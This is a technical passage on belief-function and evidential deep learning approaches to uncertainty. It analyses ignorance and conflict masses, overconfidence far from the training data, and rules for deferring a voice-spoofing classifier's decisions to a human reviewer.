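$$w_j=\beta_j(\phi_j-\mu_j)+\frac{1}{J}\Big(\beta_0+\sum_q\beta_q\mu_q\Big)$$

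where $\mu_j$ is the feature's average over the training set and $J$ is the number of features. Apart from an equal share of the adjusted bias, a feature counts as evidence only in so far as it departs from its training average. In the example, this selects the offsets −3 and 3, which cut the sum of squared weights from 36 to 18 per training call.

The table compares the two choices on three calls, all of which have a softmax probability of 0.5.

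| Call | Breath, artefacts | Zero offsets: m(Θ) | Zero offsets: κ | Least commitment: m(Θ) | Least commitment: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign present | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.90 |
| Average amounts of both | 1, 1 | 0.026 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong signs of both | 2, 2 | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.026 | 0.90 |

The two seconds of static would probably fall in the first row. With zero offsets the monitor reports complete ignorance, and with least commitment it reports strong conflict. The conflict arises because every training call contained either breathing or artefacts, so missing breath suggests a spoof and missing artefacts suggest a live speaker. This inference is sensible when the recording is clear, but static is a poor basis for it.

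Premise 1 requires an ignorance mass to reflect a real shortage of evidence about the call. Denœux's theorem shows only that there are masses that agree with the network's probabilities. Many different masses do, and no training example can show which are right. Least commitment is a reasonable rule for choosing among them cautiously, but it is a convention that does not come from the network or its training data.

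Others have fixed the offsets differently. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Denœux's reading to models that process images and text, and computes the offsets from the single input being examined instead of from a training set. In *Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping*, Capellier, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2021) tried fixing them with several sets of driving data, for networks that decide whether each point in a laser scan belongs to the road. On misclassified points, where they wanted uncertain masses, mean entropy was 0.3537 when the offsets were not adjusted and between 0.3663 and 0.3676 when they were.

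Capellier and colleagues read the higher figures as slightly more caution, but their entropy formula implies the opposite, because it gives zero for complete ignorance. If the probability is fixed at 0.9, masses of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two classes have an entropy of 0.47, while masses of 0.89 on one class and 0.11 on Θ have an entropy of zero. Since the offsets don't change the probabilities, a rise in entropy means less ignorance on at least some of the errors. The differences are small. The networks already used normalisation and weight decay (a penalty on large coefficients), which Capellier and colleagues had chosen so that training alone would give nearly optimal masses.

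### Features that are not independent

Dempster's rule also requires the features to be independent pieces of evidence, but a network computes all of them from the same input and learns them together. Suppose two features always take the same value and have coefficients of 10 and −9. On a call where both are one unit above their averages and there is no bias left to share out, $w^+$ is 10 and $w^-$ is 9. The probability is 0.73, κ is 0.9998 and $m(\Theta)$ is about 0.00003. A network with a single copy of the feature and a coefficient of 1 would compute the same probability, but with no conflict and an ignorance mass of 0.37. The conflict in the first network therefore comes entirely from splitting one coefficient across two copies of the same feature.

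Weight decay makes this less likely, since it would favour coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 over 10 and −9. Denœux recommends treating weight decay in the last layer as a rough way to apply least commitment during training. A 2024 paper by Pichon and colleagues extends a related kind of network to allow for dependence between positive and negative evidence.

With more than two classes, the coefficients themselves become unidentifiable, because adding the same number to a feature's coefficients for all classes leaves every probability unchanged. Denœux resolves this by making each feature's coefficients average zero across classes. *Uncertainty Quantification in Logistic Regression using Random Fuzzy Sets and Belief Functions* derives belief functions from the likelihood of the model's possible parameters instead of dividing up the evidence of a fitted model. These belief functions represent the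 uncertainty about future observations that remains given the data.

### Denœux's own experiments

Denœux first fitted a logistic regression to data on 462 South African men, 160 of whom had had a heart attack, using age and LDL cholesterol as inputs. With least commitment, an age above about 50 is evidence for a heart attack and a lower age is evidence against one. For LDL, the cutoff is about 6.87. A man near both cutoffs gets a high ignorance mass, and a young man with high LDL gets high conflict.

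The ignorance mass is high for the fifty-year-old man with an LDL of 6.87 because neither input helps to distinguish the classes. This fits Denœux's definition of lacking evidence, but it differs from being out-of-distribution, and he is a familiar kind of patient. A monitor that deferred on ignorance would send him to a doctor even if the training data contained many patients like him.

Choosing the more probable class gave an error rate of 31.4 per cent. Denœux compared this with interval dominance, a rule that may leave a case undecided. Interval dominance left 42.2 per cent of cases undecided and made errors on 12.0 per cent of all cases, or about 21 per cent of those it decided. Choosing the more probable class would have been wrong on about 46 per cent of the undecided cases, so the rule did identify patients for whom the model's predictions were little better than chance. But Denœux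 did not compare it with deferring the 42.2 per cent of cases with the lowest softmax confidence, so the experiment can't show that masses are better than softmax confidence for deciding when to defer.

His second experiment used artificial data from three overlapping classes. He trained a small neural network on 900 points and tested it on 15,000 more. Naming the most probable class gave an error rate of 25.7 per cent, close to the estimated minimum of 24.6 per cent for any rule that names one class. Interval dominance named a single wrong class for 17.5 per cent of the points. It named two classes for 16.5 per cent and all three for 2.8 per cent. For 1.3 per cent of all points, it named two classes and both were wrong. Picking at random within each named set would have brought the total error rate to about 28 per cent. Denœux's own estimate is 26.7 per cent, but it treats a random pick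 among three classes as wrong only one-third of the time, instead of two-thirds. In both experiments the test cases came from the same source as the training cases, and none were out-of-distribution, spoofed or adversarially perturbed.

### A ceiling on ignorance

The formulas already settle part of what would happen on such inputs. The following bound is a derivation from the definitions, not one of Denœux's results. The plausibility of any single answer includes the mass on Θ, because Θ contains every answer, and no plausibility exceeds 1. All plausibilities therefore lie between $m(\Theta)$ and 1. The softmax probabilities are proportional to them, so the ratio of the smallest probability to the largest can't be less than $m(\Theta)$:

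$$m(\Theta)\le\frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

With two classes and a confidence of 0.99, the ignorance mass is at most 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01. With ten classes and the same confidence, the least probable class has a probability of at most 0.01/9, which lowers the bound to about 0.001. The bound holds however the bias is divided, and for any other mass function whose normalised plausibilities are the softmax probabilities.

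If the bank's network classifies a cloned voice as "genuine" with a confidence of 0.99, the ignorance mass is at most 0.01, whatever the offsets. Every call with an ignorance mass above 0.5 has a softmax confidence below 0.67. If the bank switched from deferring all calls below 0.67 to deferring those with $m(\Theta)$ above 0.5, it would therefore catch no new errors. It could only defer fewer calls, for instance by leaving out those with strong conflict. For masses obtained this way, premise 3 can't hold where it would help most, on unfamiliar inputs that softmax classifies very confidently.

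Conflict has no such ceiling. If $w^+$ is 10 and $w^-$ is 5, the softmax confidence and κ are both 0.993. A monitor that kept κ could defer this prediction to a human despite the high confidence. But if all the evidence points to the wrong label, κ is zero and the monitor misses the error.

But κ grows with the number of sources, as it did with the ten detectors, and a network can have hundreds of features. If 500 features, each with a weight of only 0.05, are split evenly between the two labels, the weights for each label sum to 12.5 and κ is 0.99999. A monitor could still rank the calls by conflict, with a threshold fitted to data.

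### Confidence far from the training data

The ceiling matters because confidence does not reliably fall on unfamiliar inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in ReLU networks, a common type, confidence can instead rise towards 1 as an input is scaled up. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. Networks of such units divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input plus constants. As an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, so the confidence tends to 1. This happens in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical coefficients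 in the region.

Hein and colleagues checked this by scaling up images of random noise until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, and the theorem does not directly apply to inputs with fixed limits, such as ordinary images. Confidence did fall on real but unfamiliar images. The house-number network's confidence averaged 0.98 on its own test images and 0.73 on photographs of animals and vehicles.

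The theorem and the ceiling together imply that Denœux's ignorance mass tends to zero far from the training data in almost every direction. So a fire alarm loud enough to fall far outside the bank's training data could produce a smaller ignorance mass than a quiet one. κ may rise at the same time if the features whose values grow support both labels.

The problem lies in the architecture, since Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose features fade with distance from the training examples, tend towards equal probabilities for all classes. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that its output diverged as a ReLU network's does. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the ReLU theorem to models that learn from many patients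 at once. In its experiments, predictions reached their limiting distribution only a few years beyond the observed time points, so such limits can matter even for inputs that are not extremely far from the data.

Several repairs also exist, all of which change the network or its training. One is to average over many plausible sets of weights instead of using one. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed that doing this for the last layer alone prevents arbitrarily high confidence. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), they found that some overconfidence can remain far from the data, and removed it by adding infinitely many ReLU features in a form a computer can handle. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated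 Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data.

Layer normalisation, a widely used component that rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread, may help too. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one of these layers is enough to keep the expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Their theorem applies to infinitely wide networks that minimise squared error, so it does not by itself limit softmax confidence.

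Networks often respond quite differently to realistic high-dimensional inputs than to Hein's scaled noise. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied eight image and text datasets and found that predictions tended towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is roughly the share of each class in the training data. In the networks they examined more closely, unfamiliar inputs produced smaller features in the later layers, so the biases determined the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs.

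When features shrink and confidence falls, the ceiling rises and the monitor can report ignorance. Whether it does depends on the offsets, because each $w_j$ reduces to its offset when its feature is zero. The first row of the table shows this case. The bank's monitor would report complete ignorance about the unfamiliar call with zero offsets, but a conflict of 0.90 with Denœux's least-commitment offsets.

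## Networks trained to output ignorance

Ordinary training doesn't determine the offsets, so it can't establish whether a call with no signs of either label counts as ignorance or as conflict. Other networks have a built-in ignorance mass, which they learn together with the labels. In 2000, Denœux proposed one whose ignorance mass grows with an input's distance from learned examples. The more popular approach, evidential deep learning, trains a network to output an amount of evidence for each class. Newer random-set networks assign belief to sets of classes.

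### Evidence that fades with distance

Denœux's network stores a number of prototypes, which are points in the space of features, and training adjusts their positions. Each prototype is a source of evidence about any input near it. Tong and colleagues set out the procedure. If the input lies at a distance $d_i$ from prototype $i$, that prototype gives a total support of

$$s_i=a_i\,e^{-(\eta_i d_i)^2}$$

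Here $a_i$, between 0 and 1, is the most support the prototype can give, and $\eta_i$ determines how fast the support fades. The network learns both during training. The prototype divides $s_i$ among the classes according to how strongly it belongs to each, and leaves $1-s_i$ on Θ. Dempster's rule then combines the prototypes.

Suppose the bank's network has one prototype for "genuine" and one for "spoofed", two units apart, with $a=0.9$ and $\eta=1$ for both.

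| Call | Distance to "genuine" | Distance to "spoofed" | m(genuine) | m(spoofed) | m(Θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary genuine call | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.680 | 0.030 | 0.290 |
| Halfway between the prototypes | 1 | 1 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.503 |
| Far from both | 3 | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 |

The distant call keeps nearly all its mass on Θ, even if the training data contain no unfamiliar calls. When the masses are instead read from a ReLU network's softmax output, a distant call keeps little mass on Θ.

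Dempster's rule weakens the guarantee because it treats the prototypes as independent, although training fits all of them to the same recordings. If ten prototypes for "spoofed" each give a support of only 0.3, the combined ignorance mass is $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03. Adding prototypes can therefore make the network nearly certain even when the input only weakly resembles each one.

The other weakness is that the monitor measures distances between features, not between recordings. Tong and colleagues placed the prototypes on top of a deep convolutional network and trained all the layers together. A fire alarm may sound nothing like the training calls, but if the lower layers give it features close to the "spoofed" prototype, the monitor will classify it as spoofed with high confidence. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller features, which would be harmful only if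 a prototype were close to zero.

### Evidence as a network's output

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax function in an ordinary classifier with ReLU units. The network uses no prototypes and outputs a number $e_k\ge 0$ for each class $k$, which they call the evidence for the class.

The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible class probabilities. For the bank, it describes how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is as the probability that a call is genuine. The distribution has one parameter per class, $\alpha_k=e_k+1$. With no evidence, all the parameters are 1 and every value is equally plausible. As the evidence grows, the distribution narrows around one value.

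With $K$ classes and $S=\sum_k\alpha_k$, the belief in each class, the ignorance mass and the mean class probabilities are

$$b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

The ignorance mass $u$ is the vacuity. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, a network with ten classes has evidence of 40 for one class and none for the others, so $S$ is 50, the belief in that class is 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2. The beliefs and the vacuity always sum to one, so they form a mass function, but it gives mass only to single classes and to Θ. Such a network could not represent evidence that a voice is either replayed or synthetic but not genuine. The mean probability $\hat p_k$ equals $b_k+u/K$, which is Smets's betting probability.

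The links between beliefs, vacuity and the Dirichlet distribution come from subjective logic, a formalism that Audun Jøsang developed. It also supplies a measure of conflict, the dissonance. The balance between two non-zero beliefs is 1 if they are equal and approaches 0 as one comes to dominate:

$$Bal(b_j,b_k)=1-\frac{|b_j-b_k|}{b_j+b_k}$$

If either belief is zero, the balance is zero. The dissonance averages each class's balance with its rivals, weighted by the rivals' beliefs, and then adds up the results, weighted by the class's own belief:

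$$diss=\sum_k b_k\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq k}b_j\,Bal(b_j,b_k)}{\sum_{j\neq k}b_j}$$

Suppose the bank's network outputs no evidence for either label on the two seconds of static, and evidence of 20 for each label on the suspicious minute of speech. The static has a vacuity of 1 and a dissonance of 0. For the speech, $S$ is 42, so the vacuity is 2/42, or 0.048, and the dissonance is 0.95. The mean probability of "genuine" is 0.5 in both cases. If training produced these outputs, the bank would have the two separate numbers it wanted.

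### Confident predictions and low vacuity

Every class has a parameter of at least 1, so every mean probability is at least $1/S$. If the most probable class has probability $p_{\max}$, the other $K-1$ classes together have at least $(K-1)/S$. It follows that

$$u\le\frac{K(1-p_{\max})}{K-1}$$

A mean prediction of 0.99 limits vacuity to at most 0.02 with two classes and 0.011 with ten. This limit is looser than the one for masses read from a softmax classifier, but vacuity still can't reveal a very confident error.

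Dissonance does not help either. With two labels it is simply twice the smaller belief, and a little algebra gives

$$u+diss=2(1-p_{\max})$$

With two classes, a threshold on the sum of vacuity and dissonance is equivalent to a threshold on the confidence of the mean prediction. With more classes, the dissonance can't exceed $3(1-p_{\max})$, a limit that doesn't apply to the κ of Denœux's reading.

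An evidential network may still do better than a softmax network on confident errors, but only if its training makes the prediction itself less confident. The bank could then catch the errors by setting a threshold on the prediction's confidence. Vacuity and dissonance add a division of the remaining doubt into two parts, which is useful only if the division is right.

### What the loss teaches

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss. Sensoy and colleagues considered three and chose the squared error, because the other two produced excessively high beliefs. For an input whose label is $y$, with $y_k=1$ for the correct class and 0 for the rest, the loss is

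$$\sum_k\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2+\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right]+\lambda_t\,KL\big(Dir(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,Dir(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

The first term measures the error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which falls as evidence accumulates. The third penalizes evidence for wrong classes. It replaces the correct class's parameter with 1, which gives $\tilde\alpha$, and then measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the resulting distribution from the state of no evidence. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, so that the network doesn't converge to complete ignorance too early.

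With two labels and evidence $e_w$ for the wrong one, the penalty is $\ln(1+e_w)-e_w/(1+e_w)$. For a genuine call, the loss is 0.67 when the network outputs no evidence for either label. When it outputs evidence of 20 for each, the loss is 0.51 without the penalty and 2.60 with it. The penalty thus discourages the network from outputting the pattern that would mark the suspicious minute of speech as conflict.

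The effect is large even with unlimited data. Suppose the training set contained a million nearly identical suspicious recordings, half of them genuine and half spoofed. Minimising the formula above, with the penalty at full weight, gives evidence of about 0.12 for each label, which makes the vacuity 0.89 and the dissonance 0.11. Sensoy and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their loss. The network's output would indicate ignorance about one of the most familiar kinds of call, when it should indicate conflict.

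The reverse happens with calls that always have the same label. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) points out that the penalty applies only to wrong classes, so evidence for the correct class has no upper limit. The loss keeps falling as this evidence grows, regardless of whether the training set holds ten such calls or a million.

Sensoy and colleagues trained their evidential network on images of handwritten digits. It was 99.3 per cent accurate, against 99.4 per cent for an ordinary softmax network. When they gradually rotated an image of a 1, the softmax network classified it with high confidence as a 2 and later as a 5, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. On images of letters, the evidential network's predictions were closer to equal probabilities than those of the other methods. They measured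 this by the entropy of the mean prediction, because the other methods have no vacuity. The experiment therefore shows that the training lowered confidence on unfamiliar images, but it can't show that vacuity is a better signal than confidence.

### Why labels may not be enough

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, object to training networks to output their own ignorance. A network can learn class probabilities from the frequencies of labels. Learning a distribution over those probabilities in the same way would require a sample of probabilities drawn from that distribution. No such sample can exist, because each input has only one true set of class probabilities. The distribution is supposed to describe the network's uncertainty about those probabilities, and no label shows how uncertain the network should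 be.

The simplest case is a coin. Let $h$ be the share of heads in the training throws, $Q$ the network's distribution over the coin's bias, $L$ the loss for one throw and $R$ a penalty on certainty. The average loss is

$$h\,L(Q,\text{heads})+(1-h)\,L(Q,\text{tails})+\lambda R(Q)$$

For a given proportion of heads, the output that minimizes the loss does not depend on the number of throws. It is the same for five heads in ten throws as for half a million heads in a million throws, although we know far more about the second coin. A real network pools what it learns from similar inputs, and its training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so the amount of data may have some influence in practice. But the loss does not reward the network for reporting less ignorance when it has more data.

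Bengs and colleagues proved that, without a penalty, a learner minimizes the usual losses by putting all its probability on a single value for the coin's bias, however few throws it has seen, so it appears certain after ten throws. With a penalty, the reported uncertainty depends on the penalty's weight λ, which the designer chooses, and on the coin. If the coin is fair, concentrating on the right answer reduces the expected loss very little, so a flat distribution may give a lower total loss even when the learner knows the bias exactly.

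They illustrated this with simulated coin throws, measuring uncertainty by an entropy that is 0 for certainty about the bias and 9.97 for complete ignorance. With a fair coin and a λ of 0.00001, the entropy was 0 after only ten throws. With a λ of 10, it was 9.96 after ten throws and still 4.87 after 100,000.

These figures show uncertainty falling as data accumulate, which the formula above rules out, probably because the simulation applied the penalty once to each data set, whereas evidential networks apply it to every example. In the table of results, the entropy depends almost entirely on λ divided by the number of throws. It is 6.53 both for a λ of 0.1 with 100 throws and for a λ of 10 with 10,000 throws. The simulation is good evidence that λ controls the uncertainty, but it is weak evidence of how evidential networks respond to more data.

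Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found a mistake in two of the proofs as well. Bengs and colleagues had taken the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to be zero, when it is minus infinity. One of their theorems, about small values of λ, fails after the correction. Shen and colleagues replaced the argument with a sharper one. For a family of common losses, they showed that the best output for an input is the Dirichlet distribution with parameters

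$$\alpha_k=1+\frac{p_k}{\lambda}$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for that input. Since the $p_k$ add up to one, $S$ is $K+1/\lambda$, and the vacuity is the same for every familiar input:

$$u=\frac{K\lambda}{1+K\lambda}$$

With two labels and a λ of 0.01, every kind of call in the bank's training data should get a vacuity of about 0.02, whether the bank has a hundred examples of it or a million. The suspicious recordings that are genuine half the time would get evidence of 50 for each label, giving a dissonance of 0.98. Under Sensoy's loss, the same recordings had a vacuity of 0.89. These calls therefore count as conflict under the first loss and as ignorance under Sensoy's, though both losses belong to evidential deep learning. The closed formula does not cover Sensoy's squared error, and the general version that Shen and colleagues analyse penalises all evidence, not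 just evidence for the wrong classes.

Shen and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theorem. When they trained networks on more images, test accuracy rose, but the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. They also varied λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lower values always improved OOD detection. If λ expressed a prior belief, it would be odd for the smallest value always to be best. They conclude that these networks are better understood as OOD detectors that learn a large $S$ for familiar inputs, much like an existing method based on the overall size of a classifier's exponentiated logits.

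*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard that the networks could aim for. If one drew many training sets of the same size, trained an ordinary classifier on each, and recorded its prediction for one input, the spread of these predictions would show how much the answer depends on which data happened to be collected. Under this standard, an evidential network should output a distribution with a similar spread.

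One obstacle is that some losses depend only on the mean prediction, so evidence of 0 and 0 is as good as evidence of 20 and 20. The starting weights and the details of training then decide which the network outputs. Adding a penalty removes this ambiguity, but Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set, and λ sets the size of that budget. They proved that for any source of data, some λ makes the output differ from the standard for some input. This result is weak by itself because another λ might work.

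They also ran a simulation with two classes and one feature. They retrained an ordinary network on 100 random data sets to obtain a standard, then compared evidential networks trained on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples with that standard. Without a penalty, one type of evidential network was almost certain of its probabilities at every sample size. With a penalty, the intervals were wider but still far from the standard, especially where there were no training data. Varying λ from 0 to 0.5 did not noticeably close the gap. When they trained networks 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, the type whose loss depends only on the mean prediction gave amounts of evidence that varied widely between runs.

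Jürgens and colleagues' objection concerns what the networks' outputs mean on familiar inputs. They grant that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection needs only a ranking, and that evidential networks often do it well. Training labels provide no information about inputs absent from the training set, so how much evidence a network outputs for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

### Repairs to the method

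Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, take the missing information from the inputs themselves. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the training features of each class and use it to give a new input a familiarity score $s$ between 0 and 1. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, the Dirichlet parameters are

$$\alpha_k=e^{s z_k}$$

An input far from all the training data has an $s$ of 0, so every parameter is 1 and the network predicts equal probabilities. Like Denœux's prototypes, this design makes ignorance depend on distance. Yoon and Kim also limit how much a small change in the input can change the features, which makes distances between features more meaningful.

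They prove that the mean prediction equals that of a softmax classifier with its logits multiplied by $s$. A bank could therefore add the familiarity score to an ordinary softmax classifier and get the same probabilities without belief functions. Their formula also drops the 1 that Sensoy added to the evidence, so $K/S$ can exceed 1 and is no longer a mass. With two logits of −2 and an $s$ of 1, for example, it is 7.4. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage in two earlier methods that estimate densities, though those methods estimate them in a more complicated way.

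Other researchers have questioned the conventions in Sensoy's formula. In subjective logic, the ignorance mass, or vacuity, is $W/(W+E)$, where $E$ is the total evidence and $W$ is a weight that someone must choose. Sensoy and colleagues in effect set $W$ to the number of classes, $K$, which makes the vacuity $K/S$, where $S = K + E$. With ten classes and a total evidence of 10, the vacuity is 0.5, but it would be 0.17 if $W$ were 2. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) examines which of the method's settings are necessary. McNamara cites Gao and colleagues, whose work includes *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024), as calling $K/S$ "somewhat arbitrary" and noting that it does not follow from subjective logic.

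As long as all inputs have the same number of classes, changing $W$ moves the threshold but doesn't change the order of the vacuities. McNamara examined a case where the number differed, in a language model that other researchers had trained to choose among four answers, using vacuity to detect OOD questions. Their code assumed five possible answers for one OOD test set, although more than 99 per cent of the questions in its source collection had four. This raised the vacuity of the OOD questions regardless of their content. With standard evidential training, correcting the setting lowered the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.546, which is close to chance. On mathematics questions, which differed much more from the training questions, the AUROC was still 0.918 after the correction.

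Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) prove in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* that an evidential network learns nothing from a training example for which it outputs zero evidence, because the main part of the loss has zero gradient there. The network also learns very little from examples for which it outputs very little evidence. With ReLU units, an evidential network reached only about 36 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, far below an ordinary softmax network. To fix this, they add a loss term that encourages evidence for the correct class when the total evidence is low.

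This fault is another possible cause of high vacuity. A high value for a call may mean that the bank has no similar recordings, or that it has thousands and the network failed to learn from them. Pandey and colleagues describe their work as separate from the dispute over whether evidential uncertainty is reliable, and better training doesn't by itself resolve Bengs's objection.

Shen and colleagues offer an answer to the objection that these networks learn only from labels. They train several ordinary classifiers on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions, so that it learns from probabilities as well as labels. Its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. The bank would need to train many models but would run only the evidential network on each call.

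The new method was among the best at detecting OOD images. The advantage of such methods was clearest on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was smaller or absent. With photographs of house numbers as the OOD images, the new method had an AUPR of 94.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for Sensoy's network and 96.9 per cent for Belief Matching, whose uncertainty does not shrink with more data. A network can evidently rank unfamiliar images well even when its ignorance mass does not measure how much evidence it has.

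## Turning masses into a decision to defer

A monitor also needs a rule for acting on its masses. The usual rule for probabilities compares the loss from an error with the loss from a human review. Several rules extend this one to belief functions, and they can lead to different decisions when evidence is scarce.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow set out the standard rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong verdict costs the bank 1 and a human look costs $c$, whatever the call. If the monitor names the more probable label, its expected cost is $1-p_{\max}$, so it should defer when

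$$1-p_{\max}>c$$

With $c=0.3$, this means deferring every call with confidence below 0.7. Any confidence threshold therefore implies a ratio of error cost to review cost. The threshold of 0.965 in the hate-speech study makes sense if an error costs about 29 times as much as a review.

If one kind of error is worse than the other, the rule gives two thresholds. Suppose the loss is 10 for admitting a fraudster, 1 for turning away a customer and 0.3 for a review. The monitor should then admit a caller only if the probability of "genuine" is above 0.97, refuse if it is below 0.3, and defer in between.

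Chow's rule minimises the expected cost if the probabilities are right. The bank has little reason to trust them on a call unlike anything in the training data, and belief functions might help with such calls.

### Lower and upper expected loss

Let $L(a,t)$ be the cost of action $a$ when the true answer is $t$. A mass on a set of answers doesn't determine a single expected cost, because the answers in the set may have different costs. One can assume either the cheapest or the most expensive answer in each set:

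$$R_*(a)=\sum_{B\subseteq\Theta}m(B)\min_{t\in B}L(a,t),\qquad R^*(a)=\sum_{B\subseteq\Theta}m(B)\max_{t\in B}L(a,t)$$

These are the lower and upper expected losses. If an error has a loss of 1, naming "genuine" has a lower expected loss of $1-Pl(\text{genuine})$ and an upper expected loss of $1-Bel(\text{genuine})$. Deferring has a loss of $c$ on both measures.

Denœux describes three ways to choose. A pessimist minimises the upper loss, and so defers unless some label has a belief of at least $1-c$. An optimist minimises the lower loss, and so applies the same threshold to plausibility instead. Interval dominance discards an action only if its lower loss is at least as high as another action's upper loss, so more than one action can remain.

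*Introduction to the evclass package* (Denoeux, 2023) illustrates such rules with an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of 0.3. The table applies these costs to two calls, with masses computed from the weights of evidence in a softmax classifier.

| | Call A | Call B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for "genuine", $w^+$ | 1 | 4 |
| Evidence for "spoofed", $w^-$ | 0 | 3 |
| Softmax probability of "genuine" | 0.731 | 0.731 |
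| Conflict κ | 0 | 0.933 |
| Ignorance mass $m(\Theta)$ | 0.368 | 0.014 |
| Lower loss of naming "genuine" | 0 | 0.259 |
| Upper loss of naming "genuine" | 0.368 | 0.273 |

With softmax probabilities, naming "genuine" has an expected loss of 0.269 on either call. This is below 0.3, the loss for deferring, so Chow's rule accepts both calls. The optimist also accepts both. The pessimist defers call A, where the upper loss is 0.368, and accepts call B. Interval dominance also accepts B, but it doesn't rank "genuine" against deferring on A, because 0.3 lies between the lower and upper losses.

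The pessimistic rule therefore lets call B through, even though its κ is 0.933. Dempster's rule has already removed the conflicting mass, so the expected losses depend only on what remains. A bank that wants to defer call B because its evidence is contradictory needs a separate threshold on κ.

The distinction between ignorance and conflict matters less when the probability is one half, as it is both for a call with no evidence and for one with a weight of 3 for each label. The upper loss of naming either label is 1 on the first call and 0.513 on the second, so the pessimist defers both calls, as does Chow's rule. Interval dominance leaves all three actions open on the first call and only deferral on the second, so a bank that treats indecision as a reason to defer would also defer both. For these rules, the distinction affects only what the human is told.

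The optimistic rule defers the second call but names a label for the first. When there is no evidence, each label's lower loss is zero, so a monitor using this rule would guess a label instead of deferring.

### How often the pessimistic rule changes the decision

A short derivation from the definitions shows how rare cases like call A are. Let $p$ be the softmax probability of the more probable of two labels. The upper loss of naming that label always lies between $1-p$, when strong evidence conflicts, and $(1-p)/p$, when no evidence opposes the label. The pessimistic rule can therefore differ from Chow's only if

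$$1-c<p<\frac{1}{1+c}$$

With $c=0.3$, this covers confidences between 0.70 and 0.77. With $c=0.1$, the range is 0.900 to 0.909, and with $c=0.035$, the value implied by the hate-speech threshold, it is only 0.965 to 0.966. The more an error costs relative to a review, the less the masses can change the decision. This limits their usefulness in safety monitors, where errors usually cost more than reviews.

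The range is wider for Dirichlet-based networks if one compares the pessimistic rule with Chow's rule on the mean prediction. It then runs from $1-c$ to $1-c/2$, or from 0.70 to 0.85 when the deferral cost $c$ is 0.3.

The same derivation applies to the heart-attack data, where interval dominance left 42.2 per cent of patients undecided. With two classes and no separate action for deferring, interval dominance leaves a patient undecided when neither class has a belief of at least one half. This can happen only if the softmax confidence is below two-thirds, so a confidence threshold of two-thirds would also have excluded every undecided patient.

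### How pessimistic to be

A bank need not choose between complete optimism and complete pessimism. Denœux's review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$R_\alpha(a)=\alpha R^*(a)+(1-\alpha)R_*(a)$$

The pessimism index α runs from 0 to 1 and can be interpreted as the decision-maker's own probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly. On call A, the bank should defer only if α is above 0.815, which is rather pessimistic for a call with some evidence in its favour and none against it. On call B, the bank should not defer at any value of α.

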